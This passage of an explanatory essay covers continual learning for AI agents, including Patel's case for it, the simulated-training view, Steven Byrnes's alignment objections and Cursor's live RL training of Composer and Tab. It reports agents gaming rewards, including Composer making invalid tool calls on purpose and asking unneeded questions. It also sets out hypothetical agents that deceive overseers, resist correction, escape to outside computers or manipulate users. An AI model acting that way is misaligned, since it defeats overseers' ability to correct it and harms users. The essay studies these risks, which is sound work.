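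He gives two reasons why success would matter so much, both about scale. The first is that developers already spend the compute that produces the experience. He estimates that 30 to 50% of a lab's compute goes to serving users and does almost nothing to improve the model, though he cites no source. Even if half of all compute serves users and the other half improves models, making the first half do both would only double the compute behind improvement. Scoring the attempts and updating the weights would also take compute. Developers also use some of this experience already, as when Cursor builds training tasks that resemble its users' requests.

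Patel's stronger claim is that developers need deployment data to find out what people want done, how their organisations work and which mistakes the model makes there. He compares today's models to a brilliant graduate student who studies one case after another but is never allowed to take an internship.

The other reason is that copies of a model could pool what they learn. A human expert can pass on only part of her experience, and slowly, whereas agents in thousands of jobs could all contribute to one set of weights. In December Patel reported a suggestion by the researcher Beren Millidge that specialised agents might learn on the job and send what they learned back to a "hive mind" model, which would absorb it in batches. Patel had written in June 2025 that a model learning every job in this way might quickly become a superintelligence without any further advance in algorithms. He is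 more cautious in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, where he expects continual learning to arrive in stages that competitors soon copy, and returns to diminish as deployment grows. The first thousand consulting agents would each learn a great deal and the next thousand less, and he doubts that the millionth would see anything important that the others had missed.

Pooling could partly make up for the lack of replays. If ten thousand agents each handle a similar complaint, together they have made roughly ten thousand attempts at one task, although each started from a different point. A commenter on the December essay took the idea further, suggesting that a collective of agents could notice which skill it lacked, build environments to practise it and learn faster than people do, even if it needed a thousand times as much data. The commenter made an exception for winning a war, because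 nobody can send a thousand copies into a thousand different wars. Founding the first successful private rocket company has the same problem.

The knowledge Patel values most is also the hardest to pool. XLANG Lab found that organisations rarely publish their real workflows, often because these involve sensitive data or proprietary tools. A law firm would not want the other side to get advice from a model that had learned from the firm's negotiations. Removing names doesn't help when what the model learned is itself confidential, such as the lowest price a supplier will accept.

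Lessons from different workplaces can also contradict each other. The coding assistant's query-library rule, for example, held at only one firm. Patel accepts that knowledge this specific doesn't fit into a shared training run. Pooling lessons could therefore produce a model that is very good at the work in general but still has to learn how each workplace operates.

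## The view that simulated training and long context will be enough

An agent might learn how a workplace operates without any change to its weights, if it is good enough at using what it reads and its own notes. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel says he thinks the leading developers are betting on this. On his account, they expect a model that has practised millions of checkable tasks in thousands of varied environments to acquire general problem-solving skills and to keep working on an open-ended task for weeks, despite mistakes and ambiguity. The model would then learn at work through long context and stored notes, and new releases would bring other improvements to every user.

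Patel estimates that models learn a millionth as efficiently as people during training, but optimists answer that a developer trains a model once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. After release, what matters is how quickly the model learns within a session, and that has been improving with more RL. Optimists also note that researchers once thought language processing had many fundamental problems, and that larger models and more compute solved most of them.

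To fix the coding assistant that kept ignoring its firm's query library, a developer could train it in thousands of invented firms, each with its own house rules. Some rules would be written in the documentation, and others would be known only to a simulated colleague who complains when the agent breaks them. An agent that earned high rewards in all these firms would have learned to look for rules before writing code and to record any correction. At the real firm, it would find the library on its first day or make a note after the first complaint, without any training on the firm's data.

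### Unnecessary, easy or not urgent

Patel describes the bet in order to argue against it. Some of the people he disagrees with claim that agents will never need weight updates from use, while others claim only that agents can do without them for the next few years.

Nathan Lambert comes closest to the strong form of this view. In a passage quoted by Transformer, he calls continual learning "the ultimate algorithmic nerd snipe", meaning an attractive puzzle that distracts researchers from more useful work. He thinks further scaling will produce "something indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free". In his essay on what comes next in RL, he is less confident about scaling. He gives a definite forecast only for the next few years, in which he expects frequent releases that feel like continual learning. He thinks a method that let large models truly learn from use would be an unexpected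 scientific breakthrough.

Zvi Mowshowitz objects to Patel's view by arguing that AI could transform society even without continual learning. This objection is weaker because it concerns only what models roughly like today's could do.

In August 2025 Dario Amodei, who is often counted on this side, said that Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning was "another of those problems that is not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Neither remark makes clear what kind of solution they had in mind. If they meant longer contexts and better notes, they support this view. If they meant a new way to update weights, they agree with Patel about what is missing and disagree only about how hard it is to supply.

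### How practice can teach an agent to learn

The idea that training can produce a learner has a precise form, which researchers call meta-reinforcement learning:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{M\sim p}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right], \qquad a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\,\cdot \mid h_t)$$

$M$ is a task drawn from a collection $p$ of simulated tasks, and $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. The agent chooses each action $a_t$ based on $h_t$, the record of everything it has seen and done so far in that task, including its failures. The weights $\theta$ stay the same for all $T$ steps, so the agent can improve during a task only by using the record.

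If $p$ contains few tasks, the agent can get a high reward by recognising which one it faces and repeating what worked in training. If $p$ contains a huge number, the agent can't memorise them all, and it does better with a general procedure of trying actions, observing the results and keeping what works. *OmniRL* (2025) measured this effect by varying the number of training tasks. Agents that had specialised in identifying tasks needed fewer attempts on familiar problems but often failed to generalise. With enough randomly generated tasks, *OmniRL*'s agents could learn in environments they had never encountered, including standard exercises such as crossing a frozen lake and controlling a pendulum, and even some multiplayer games.

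*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) reported an earlier and more impressive result. It used RL to train an agent called AdA on a vast range of simulated three-dimensional tasks. AdA adapted to problems held out from training as quickly as people did, testing hypotheses and then using what it found.

These results are good evidence that RL can produce learning within a context. They are much weaker evidence about learning in offices, because the new tasks were simulated too. A firm's work comes from some other collection of tasks, say $q$, which does not appear in the formula. Simulated training will be enough only if developers can make $p$ so broad that little in $q$ is unfamiliar to the agent, or if the agent's learned procedure also works well outside $p$.

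### From simulated tasks to unfamiliar work

Patel discussed this step with three researchers in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026). John Schulman co-founded OpenAI and is chief scientist at Thinking Machines. Beren Millidge is chief technology officer of Zyphra, which develops open models. Charlie O'Neill heads model training at Baseten, an AI infrastructure company.

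Patel asked which technical obstacle would most likely be responsible if there were still no superintelligence in 2036. Millidge described AI that excels at everything people put into a benchmark or training environment but fails elsewhere because of a persistent "sim-to-real gap", the robotics term for the performance a machine loses when it moves from simulation to the physical world. He thinks this outcome is unlikely because RL already generalises in practice. For it to happen, generalisation would have to prove extremely hard and continual learning would have to stay unsolved, so he still treats continual learning as relevant.

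Schulman's remarks give the optimists their best historical argument, and also a reason for caution. In *我们距离RSI还有多远*, an account of the discussion on a Chinese news site, 张 quotes him as saying that the most important advances have often been kinds of generalisation that nobody had reason to expect. Early on at OpenAI, some people thought that predicting the next token could not lead to intelligence, because the important parts of a text would be lost in the noise, but it worked. Training on tasks with checkable answers then improved models on tasks that are harder to check. But Schulman also said that it is hard to predict when such generalisation will happen. A company that plans to rely on it for litigation or sales therefore can't tell in advance whether it will occur.

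Millidge said that RL works so well because, by the time it starts, training on large amounts of synthetic reasoning has already brought a model about 80% of the way to its final form. RL then adjusts this strong starting point. If he is right, an agent's success in an unfamiliar field may depend as much on what its earlier training covered as on how many environments it practised in.

The evidence on task length is also mixed. Amodei's remark about context lengths is evidence against the bet only if Patel interprets it correctly, and O'Neill is more optimistic about moving from short tasks to long ones. According to 张, he said that a model's pass rate on a single task can jump from 0.5% to 90%, and that many such jumps, together with "horizon generalization" across tasks of different lengths, add up to steady overall progress.

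Lambert's account of Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for writing long research reports, fits O'Neill's view. OpenAI said it trained the tool on browsing and programming tasks with the same RL methods as its first reasoning model. In his Interconnects essay, Lambert infers that the model practised the parts of a long job, and that prompting and longer running times put them together. He doubts that RL can train the whole job from start to finish. In mid-2025 a model typically produced 10,000 to 100,000 tokens per answer in training, whereas the jobs people hoped to train next would take one million to 100 million. With one reward at the end of such a long attempt, training could reinforce many hard-to-detect intermediate steps that gamed the reward. He also notes that robotics researchers, who have faced similar problems for years, don't get their best results from end-to-end RL. His optimism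 about scaling therefore depends on short skills combining into long ones.

By 2026 they were combining to some extent. Claude models could fully complete between a fifth and a third of the long workflows in *OSWorld 2.0* without learning from live use. But the test takes place largely in replica websites, so it measures how well skills transfer from one simulation to another, and a good score would not rule out Millidge's gap.

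Timothy B. Lee thinks the gap between simulation and reality already explains why AI has changed some professions much more than others. *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* (Lee, 2026) contrasts walking with hammering. The robotics company Figure trained a robot to walk in simulation, and the real robot then walked without any adjustment. Hammering a nail is much harder to transfer, because a small error in the simulated friction between hammer and hand can teach a technique that fails in reality. Lee believes white-collar work has the same problem. Models have advanced very quickly in programming, mathematics and cybersecurity, but lawyers, architects and salespeople use them without seeing their professions transformed.

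A simulation bottleneck could explain this pattern, but so could other causes, such as slow adoption. Lee himself observes that programmers have not suffered mass unemployment either, even though code is easy to simulate. Schulman gave a more general explanation, which is that a new model amazes people for about a month and then begins to seem dumb because its weakest abilities limit what it can do. A model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make a researcher a hundred times as productive if it has poor judgment or can't adequately check its own work.

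Even in robotics, the case for simulation includes a role for real experience. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder expects robots to follow the path of language models, with large-scale imitation first and then RL in simulation. But he describes the remaining research problem as getting from the real world to a simulator and back. Someone would still have to collect real data for the simulator, though robots would not need to learn while serving customers.

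### Fitting six months of work into a context

Patel reports that optimists answer his point about new employees by saying that if people need six months to become useful, the context window should hold six months of work. Transformer puts the largest windows at one to two million tokens, and two million is roughly 25 novels. An agent that did eight tasks a day, each involving 250,000 tokens of files, tool output and reasoning, would fill a two-million-token window on the first day. Six months, or about 125 working days, would need 250 million tokens.

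If the agent instead writes 500 tokens of notes after each task, it has 500,000 tokens of notes after six months, a quarter of the window. It can also keep detailed records on disk and retrieve them when needed. Because only the notes fit in the window, the argument depends on how much of the experience they preserve.

Developers can use ordinary RL in a simulated environment to train agents to take better notes. After an agent finishes a task and writes its notes, a fresh copy could attempt related tasks with those notes in its context. The first agent's reward would include the copy's score, minus a small penalty for the length of the notes. Adding unrelated tasks would teach the agent when to ignore a note.

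Two researchers from Prime Intellect, which is building a platform for sharing RL environments, expect models to manage their own context. As Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments* explains, a model could keep its material in a running Python program and call other models to work on parts of it, so that it needs only a small portion in its own window at any time. Will Brown, one of the two, also asked whether a company would rather have the smartest person in history or someone who has worked there for 30 years. Supporters of simulated training and long context have to show that the smartest person, given the longtime employee's files, would soon be just as useful.

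In *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era*, O'Neill and Partridge (2026) argue that longer contexts won't be enough, because a language model has to store data for every token in its context. This store, the KV cache, soon takes up more memory than the weights. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each needs 140 gigabytes for them. If it has 80 layers and stores 2,048 numbers per layer for each token, also at two bytes each, every token adds about 330 kilobytes, and the cache becomes larger than the weights at around 430,000 tokens. More economical designs can raise that threshold, but a cache that grows with every token still becomes expensive over months of work. O'Neill and Partridge conclude that knowledge must move into the weights, and that this is feasible only for specialised models. Their employer may well benefit if companies want such models, but the memory problem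 is real. It is a stronger objection to keeping a model's whole experience in context than to having the model keep notes.

Jerry Tworek, who worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, says in The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes* that models don't have a very good way to update their beliefs after a failure. More memory won't fix this. A long context preserves the record of a failed attempt, but the model still has to draw the right lesson from it. *OmniRL* and AdA suggest that training can teach models to do this in small worlds. Tworek left OpenAI to work on the problem, so he evidently doesn't expect more of the same training to solve it.

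### Releases in place of live updates

Improvements that don't fit into notes would arrive with the next model release. Lambert expects developers to ship intermediate checkpoints. They would train each one on preferences and safety while the main training run continued. An agent that switches to the new model can keep its notes.

The three researchers in Patel's discussion expect this cycle to speed up, from a release every three months to weekly, daily and eventually hourly releases. They think continual learning will be solved only then. Millidge added that a developer can't keep extending the same model, because its progress eventually levels off and a new base model has to replace it. O'Neill described a similar limit for a single firm's agent, which starts to forget its general abilities after hundreds of tiny updates by fine-tuning or distillation. He said RL updates do less damage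 but also add little new knowledge.

Another reason Lambert prefers releases and notes is that he doesn't want large companies to offer live learning to the public. He compares it to TikTok's feed, which learns a user's interests within minutes, and expects a stronger system with access to private conversations to be worse. He thinks remembered chats would provide much of the benefit at less risk, and that small models that learn on a user's own device might too. Those small models would still learn from use, so his objection is mainly to who would control the process.

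Faster releases would also weaken the contrast with live updates. A model released hourly but trained only in simulations would not reflect what had gone wrong for users that morning. If developers trained it on that morning's sessions, they would be frequently updating shared weights from live feedback, which is unnecessary according to the strong claim.

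## The view that such agents could not yet be kept aligned

In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), a reply to Silver and Sutton, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agrees that the most powerful future systems will be RL agents that learn mainly from experience. But he thinks nobody knows how to write a reward that would make such an agent care about people. He expects an agent trained on the rewards Silver and Sutton propose to cooperate while this serves its goals, and to turn on its users once it can gain by doing so.

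Byrnes calls an AI aligned if it is trying to do what its developers intended. He leaves aside cases where people are confused about what they want, because he thinks even the clear cases, such as an AI waiting for a chance to kill its programmers, are unsolved.

The agents he has in mind plan with a learned model of the world. They rate each plan with a value function, a network that learns to predict how much reward will follow. He considers them less like language models than like MuZero, a game-playing program that the essay cites as an example of this kind of planning. In 2025 he wrote that nobody had yet invented RL algorithms good enough to build such an agent for the open world.

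### How an agent gets the wrong goal

Specification gaming, also known as reward hacking, occurs when an agent is rewarded for behaviour that its developers did not want. An agent playing the boat-racing game Coast Runners got a high score by spinning in circles while on fire, although its developers wanted it to follow the course.

In goal misgeneralisation, the agent learns a different goal that happened to fit its past rewards. This can occur even when the reward is right, because the reward function rates only what has already happened. To judge a plan in advance, the agent has to rely on its value function. A standard method for training one, temporal-difference learning, uses this update:

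$$V(s)\leftarrow V(s)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)\right]$$

$V(s)$ is the reward the agent expects from situation $s$ onwards, $r$ is the reward it receives on moving to the next situation $s'$, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. The correction depends on $r$, which the agent receives only after it acts, so it comes too late if the action was to copy the agent to another computer or to edit the reward function.

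Byrnes's clearest example is a person who refuses to try an addictive drug, although her brain would reward her strongly for taking it. Her value function rates taking the drug as bad, so she never receives the reward that could change her mind. Some people with an addiction go further and take a medicine that makes alcohol or opioids less rewarding. This is sensible for them, but a developer would be alarmed by an AI agent that protected its goals from the reward meant to correct them.

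Good behaviour in training does not reveal which goal an agent has learned. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* describes three common predictions about powerful AI: it will want reward for its own sake, it will have a mixture of habits that depend on context, or it will pursue an almost arbitrary long-term goal. Any of these AIs could score well in training.

Learning from deployment partly helps here. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes argues that an agent that never stops learning soon corrects most misgeneralised goals, because it receives a reward for each new thing it does. A model with frozen weights would repeat the mistake until the next release. He makes exceptions for actions that cannot be undone and experiences that the agent deliberately avoids, like the drug.

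### Why trial and error may stop working

To deal with either failure, RL researchers train an agent and watch what it does. If they don't like the result, they switch it off, change the reward or the training environment, and try again. Byrnes thinks this works well and will keep working for a while. In a comment under his reply, he predicted that developers would soon fix the dishonesty of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 without new ideas.

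The method works only if people notice the bad behaviour and the agent cannot prevent the correction. Byrnes argues that a sufficiently good planner will plan around correction like any other obstacle, much as a person who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch. Even without an instinct for survival, an agent that wants to make paperclips can foresee that a new reward would lead to fewer paperclips. It might therefore behave well while people are watching and look for a way to run on computers they don't control.

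A clumsy attempt to deceive developers could serve as a warning. But they would probably respond with more training, and the signs could disappear either because the agent had stopped deceiving them or because it had become better at it. Byrnes expects developers to congratulate themselves in both cases.

In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he extends the argument to almost every reward function in the research literature. These functions rate what an agent visibly does, so they can punish a lie only if something detects it. Suppose an undetected lie earns the agent 1, a detected lie earns −9, and honesty earns 0. If $d$ is the chance of detection, a lie has an expected reward of $(1-d)-9d=1-10d$, which is higher than the reward for honesty whenever $d$ is below 10%. Training therefore favours an agent that lies when it is unlikely to get caught over one that is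 always honest. Better detection reduces the opportunities for such lies, but someone has to keep improving it as the agent becomes more skilled.

How much this matters depends on how many faults are hard to detect. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, as saying that alignment would be one of the easy problems if developers only had to train away easily detectable bad behaviour. Byrnes's expectation about o3 is consistent with that, and his case rests on the faults that developers would not detect.

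*Foom & Doom 2* argues that continuous learning makes alignment harder. As an agent accumulates knowledge, it understands its surroundings differently and sees different options, so the results of a safety test may no longer apply a few months later. Continuous learning also complicates a common proposal, which is to have a weaker but trusted AI check a sample of the agent's decisions. If the agent has spent six months working out a strategy for a new company, a supervisor that missed those months can't judge one decision in isolation. Byrnes thinks checking one decision in a thousand would be almost as hard as redoing the project. He probably overstates this, because a supervisor can recognise a forged invoice without understanding the company's strategy. The problem is also worse for an individual agent that learns as it works than for a shared model, which the provider can test before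 each update.

### Rewards based on user satisfaction

Byrnes argues that Silver and Sutton's health agent could raise its user's step count by attaching her tracker to a paint shaker, or improve her sleep by drugging her. With enough power, it could force her to exercise and stop her from switching it off. An agent helping a user learn Spanish over five years could have copies of itself earn or steal money in case that proved useful, or bribe the examiner. An agent would need very little ability to fake a step count, but far more than any health adviser needs to take a user prisoner.

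The two-level scheme is supposed to catch such behaviour because the reward function changes when the user reports that she is unhappy. Silver repeated the essay's paperclip argument on a DeepMind podcast, though he said he did not claim to have the answers.

But training can use only a record of the user's satisfaction, such as a rating or her tone of voice. An agent can improve that record by serving her better, but also by influencing what she feels or reports, or by tampering with the record. The world model that Silver and Sutton propose would make it easier to influence her, since it would predict both her heart rate and what she will say. An agent that foresees a complaint can remove the cause or work out which excuse would satisfy her.

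Byrnes interprets the scheme as a small learning system inside the reward function. It uses feedback from something like a "good" button and a "bad" button to choose how much weight to give each of perhaps 100 measurements. He says he may have misread the essay, which is vague on this point. If he read it correctly, the scheme searches a space of possible rewards. He calls this space a "100-dimensional snake pit" because he thinks a powerful agent would behave dangerously under every reward in it. A footnote in the essay suggests that human feedback could instead be the agent's single overall reward, but then the agent would gain directly by manipulating the person who gives the feedback.

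His claim that every combination is dangerous rests on examples and holds only for a very capable agent. If an agent can only recommend walks and podcasts, shifting reward weight from steps to sleep should work much as Silver and Sutton describe.

Byrnes also considers rewarding the agent only for what happens in the next hour. This would give it less reason to accumulate money or resist being switched off, but it would also remove the long-term planning that the essay presents as a main advantage of these agents.

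Silver and Sutton concede that agents acting alone for long periods leave people fewer opportunities to intervene. In defence of the approach, they compare correcting a reward to the way people set goals for each other and revise them when someone games the system. This works between people partly because an employee usually can't stop her manager from changing a target. They also argue that physical experiments take time, which may slow any AI that is improving itself. That is plausible for drug trials, but much less so for work done entirely in software.

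Their other argument is that an agent aware of its surroundings could notice human distress and change its behaviour, which a fixed system might fail to do. Byrnes accepts that the agent would notice, but argues that it would try to prevent the distress only if its reward had taught it to. He compares this to watching someone queue for ice cream. You learn what they want and how they get it, but this gives you a reason to join the queue only if you already want ice cream.

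### Starting from human behaviour

Language models may be different, because they learn from human text before any RL begins. *Success without dignity* suggests that pretraining could give an AI the ordinary human concept of doing what its supervisor hopes for. The AI might also learn the concept of fooling the supervisor, but basic audits could make fooling the supervisor hard for a system of roughly human ability. *How hard a problem is alignment* likewise cites the properties of language models as the main reason concern has fallen over the past half-decade, though it still expresses doubt that alignment research will be finished in time.

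Byrnes partly agrees. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he says pretraining turns observations of human writing directly into model behaviour. Kindness in human text is rarely a cover for betrayal, so he thinks a model that imitates that kindness is probably not hiding anything either.

He attributes about 99% of a language model's ability to imitation, and illustrates this with invented figures. Suppose a model's chance of producing a difficult proof is $10^{-50}$ before training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after RLHF and 30% after RLVR. Pretraining multiplies the chance by $10^{47}$, and the two RL stages together multiply it by only 300. On a logarithmic scale, pretraining accounts for about 95% of the improvement. That share depends heavily on the starting figure, but the example shows how RL can look decisive to a user while mostly selecting among abilities the model already has.

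Byrnes thinks this protection weakens as developers use more RL. RLHF rewards friendly behaviour whether it is sincere or will last only until an opportunity arises. RLVR rewards success by any means, which he expects to favour insincere friendliness. His evidence is thin. He cites heavy users who found that reasoning models lied and cheated more than earlier ones, and acknowledges that faulty training environments, which developers can repair, were partly responsible.

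Ryan Greenblatt replied in the comments that developers could move gradually from language models to agents like MuZero, for instance by using a language model as one component. He expects RLHF, methods for inspecting a model's internal workings, and methods for controlling untrusted models to carry over to the new agents, which would save developers from starting again.

Byrnes restated his position in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. He argues that if language models continue to depend on imitation, they will never get far beyond human knowledge, and developers will eventually turn to another design that can. If developers instead find a way to push language models that far, the models will have to choose actions and ideas by their results, and the influence of human text will fade.

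Byrnes asks readers to imagine millions of language models in a sealed virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. To make progress like that of human civilisation, they would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. Errors would build up if they kept whatever seemed right, while keeping whatever worked would let results shape more and more of their behaviour. A commenter objected that people also learn by pursuing goals, and that a model with human-like motives might use those motives to guide its learning. In reply, Byrnes says he thinks people stay decent because innate social drives reward them for it throughout their lives, whereas a model's pretraining happens once and later learning can dilute it.

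This should worry some existing companies more than others. Cursor makes frequent small updates to a model that already imitates human programmers. Ineffable Intelligence plans to use no human data, so its agents would lack the protection that Byrnes attributes to today's language models.

### Whether reward hacking would hold back progress

Several commenters on Byrnes's reply suggested that agents might never become capable enough to be dangerous. One argued that AlphaZero became superhuman because games offer almost no way to hack the reward. In open-ended work, an agent could learn to write papers that look good but are wrong, which would not make it a better scientist. If so, developers would have to solve reward hacking before they could build very capable agents, and the solution would also help with alignment.

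Byrnes answered by describing a simple reward button. The user tells the agent to earn a billion dollars and presses the button only once the money is in the bank and she is sure she won't regret it. She doesn't need to understand how the agent did it, just as people can tell whether an umbrella works without knowing how to make one. He expects this to produce useful and profitable agents until one becomes able to seize the button. He says it would not work for alignment research because people often find mistaken arguments about alignment convincing.

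The commenter replied that waiting for people to grade results would be slow and would lose much of the value of automation. The button also requires an agent that can learn from a single reward at the end of a long project, which Patel says current models cannot do. Developers who depend on frequent automatic rewards therefore have to reduce reward hacking to make progress, as the commenter says. They would be under much less pressure to do so if they had an agent that could learn from rare outcomes.

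Another commenter thought the important question was how capable agents would be when correction failed. If it failed early, developers would have to invest in alignment, and if it failed late, AI might already have helped solve the problem. The dangerous case is in between, when AI can automate research into more powerful AI but not research into alignment.

### How strong the agent would have to be

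The boat example shows that specification gaming does not require great intelligence. An agent can also mislead a user or exploit a badly written test without a long-term plan. For the catastrophe Byrnes predicts, however, an agent would have to pursue a goal consistently over a long period, predict what its developers will notice, deceive them repeatedly and keep running after they try to stop it. An agent could do some of these things without being able to combine them against people determined to stop it.

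The argument also assumes that nobody finds a better kind of reward first. Byrnes thinks one probably exists, and in *Foom & Doom 2* he explains why he is less pessimistic than some of his colleagues. Evolution could shape human desires only indirectly, through innate drives that act over a lifetime of learning, whereas developers can write an agent's drives themselves. He also thinks a very capable agent could care about how it acts as well as about the eventual outcome. His main evidence that intelligence and kindness can go together is that people have both. He believes human social drives respond to what a person is thinking as well as to what they do, and he is trying to work out how. Nobody knows the genome's instructions for compassion and for following norms, but he guesses they would fit into a few dozen to a few hundred lines of code.

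## How everyday use is turned into weight updates

Cursor has published the most detailed account of a commercial model that learns from its users. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues explained how the company updates its coding model, Composer, through "real-time RL". Simulated coding environments remain the main way to train such models, and Jackson and colleagues say they have worked very well. But a simulation has to imitate the user as well as the computer, and people are much harder to imitate. Training on real sessions avoids the errors that come from imitating users.

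### Composer's five-hour cycle

Each cycle has five steps:

1. Cursor serves the current checkpoint, a saved version of the model's weights, to its users.
2. The editor records how they respond, and Cursor's data pipelines turn billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
3. The training system works out how to adjust all the weights and applies the changes.
4. Cursor runs the new version through its test suites, including its own CursorBench, to make sure that it hasn't become significantly worse.
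5. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the new version and the next cycle begins.

The whole process takes about five hours. Speed matters because every update makes the existing data less useful. Suppose Composer writes too many comments in its code and users delete them. After one update, it writes far fewer. If Cursor then trained on the same sessions again, it would keep penalising a habit the model had already dropped, and the model might stop writing comments altogether. Jackson and colleagues keep the data fully or almost fully on-policy partly because training on older data is more likely to push a behaviour too far.

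The batches have to be large because user reactions are noisy. A programmer might delete an edit because it contains a bug or because she has changed her plans. Suppose users keep half of all edits, and a better style of editing would raise that to 51%. In a sample of 100 edits, chance typically moves the observed rate by about five percentage points, which hides the improvement. In a sample of a million, chance moves it by about 0.05 points. Only a product with many users can collect that much fresh data in a few hours.

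Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which compares two versions on live users. The test ran in Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model. Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses came 10.3% faster. These gains are modest. If the 2.28% is a relative change and users had been keeping 80% of edits, they would now keep about 82%. Cursor measured its own product and published no error bars, sample sizes or starting rates. Given Cursor's traffic, the differences are probably not due to chance, but they are hard to interpret. Users may have complained less partly because they waited less. A model trained on user reactions should also do better on measures of those reactions, even if its code has no fewer bugs.

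The cycle also depends on short tasks. Most users currently react within an hour of an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background for hours, so users will respond less often but will judge finished work. Each reaction would then be clearer, but Cursor would need longer to collect enough of them.

### How Tab learned when to suggest nothing

Cursor first used the technique on Tab, a feature that predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, which she can accept by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025) reports in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. The next edit is sometimes impossible to predict, and a wrong suggestion distracts the programmer. One remedy is a separate filter that hides some suggestions. A programmer who examined GitHub Copilot, a competing assistant, in 2022 found that it used a small second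 model to score the situation on 11 features and hid the suggestion if the score was below 15%. Cursor wanted Tab itself to learn when to suggest nothing.

Suppose a suggestion should appear only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. Jain's simplified reward gives 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If $p$ is the chance of acceptance, showing the suggestion has an expected reward of

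$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

A suggestion with a 40% chance of being accepted has an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance has an average reward of −0.15. A model that maximises this reward therefore makes no suggestion when the chance of acceptance is below 25%. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether Tab can offer more suggestions elsewhere in the code.

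Each request to Tab produces only one result, so Jain's formula uses no baseline and multiplies each attempt's direction of change by its reward. This makes the updates noisier, but a product with hundreds of millions of requests a day can average out a lot of noise.

RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public reconstruction of this loop. Its developers modified an open-source editor plugin to report whether the user pressed Tab within ten seconds. They did not have enough users, so a language model scored the suggestions from 0 to 10 instead. The average score of a model with 1.5 billion weights rose from 4.5 to 6.9, while a model with 32 billion weights from the same family scored 6.5. So the update can work with one attempt per request, but the experiment does not show whether programmers would have preferred the suggestions, because the same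 language model supplied both the rewards and the test scores.

Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out each Tab checkpoint and collect the data for the next step. The finished model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same number of requests, users would have accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and rejected far fewer. Tab seems to have learned from live feedback mainly when not to make a suggestion.

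### Two loopholes in Composer's reward

Cursor deliberately gave Tab no penalty for staying silent. Composer found two ways to avoid penalties that Cursor had not intended.

Composer often calls tools, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, and Composer learned to make invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail the task. A failed attempt with only valid calls received a negative reward, while a discarded attempt didn't affect the weights. On hard tasks, training therefore made these failed attempts less likely and invalid calls more likely. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

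The other loophole involved clarifying questions. Part of the reward came from the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking a question instead. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. Tab's reward favors making a suggestion when the chance of acceptance is above 25%, but a quirk in Composer's reward meant that asking was never worse than editing. The share of Composer's responses with edits began to fall, and would have dropped steeply if Cursor had not noticed through monitoring and changed the reward.

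Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also more likely to be caught. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users want their work done, so they argue that each hack effectively becomes a bug report. This argument is reasonable for an agent that keeps asking questions, but much weaker for hacks that users like or can't see. Cursor detected the drop in edits from its own statistics.

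### One correction, two updates

Users often say what was wrong with an answer, and a reward leaves that information out. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether water is wet and wants the answer YES or NO. The model replies "YES, water is wet," and the user complains that she had asked for YES or NO only.

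To train on a score, the developer has a judge read the complaint and give the answer a reward, such as −1. Without a baseline, every token in the answer receives that −1. The update therefore lowers the probability of both the unwanted explanation and the correct "YES". Training corrects the error on "YES" only over many conversations, as other users reward short answers that begin with it.

To learn from the words, the developer puts the complaint into the model's context and computes how probable each token of the original answer would now be. The model doesn't need to write a new answer. The advantage of each token is the change in its log-probability:

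$$A_i=\log q(y_i)-\log \pi_\theta(y_i)$$

Here $y_i$ is the $i$-th token of the answer, $\pi_\theta(y_i)$ is the probability that the model gives it without the complaint, and $q(y_i)$ is the probability with the complaint. Both probabilities also depend on the conversation so far and on the earlier tokens of the answer. With invented probabilities, the two updates look like this:

| Token in the answer | Probability without the complaint | Probability with the complaint | Advantage from the words | Advantage from the score |
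|---|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.80 | 0.90 | +0.12 | −1 |
| , | 0.70 | 0.07 | −2.30 | −1 |
| water | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | −1 |
| is | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | −1 |
| wet | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | −1 |

Nearly all of the penalty falls on the comma because the answer should have stopped before it. After the comma, "water" is a likely next word even with the complaint in the model's context. After the update, when someone asks for only YES or NO, the model is less likely to continue past the first word, even before anyone complains.

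This is a form of self-distillation. The model with the complaint in its context is the teacher, and the same model without it is the student. Training brings the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's by reducing the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For a single position in the answer, with student probabilities $\pi_\theta(v)$ and teacher probabilities $q(v)$ for each possible next token $v$, it is

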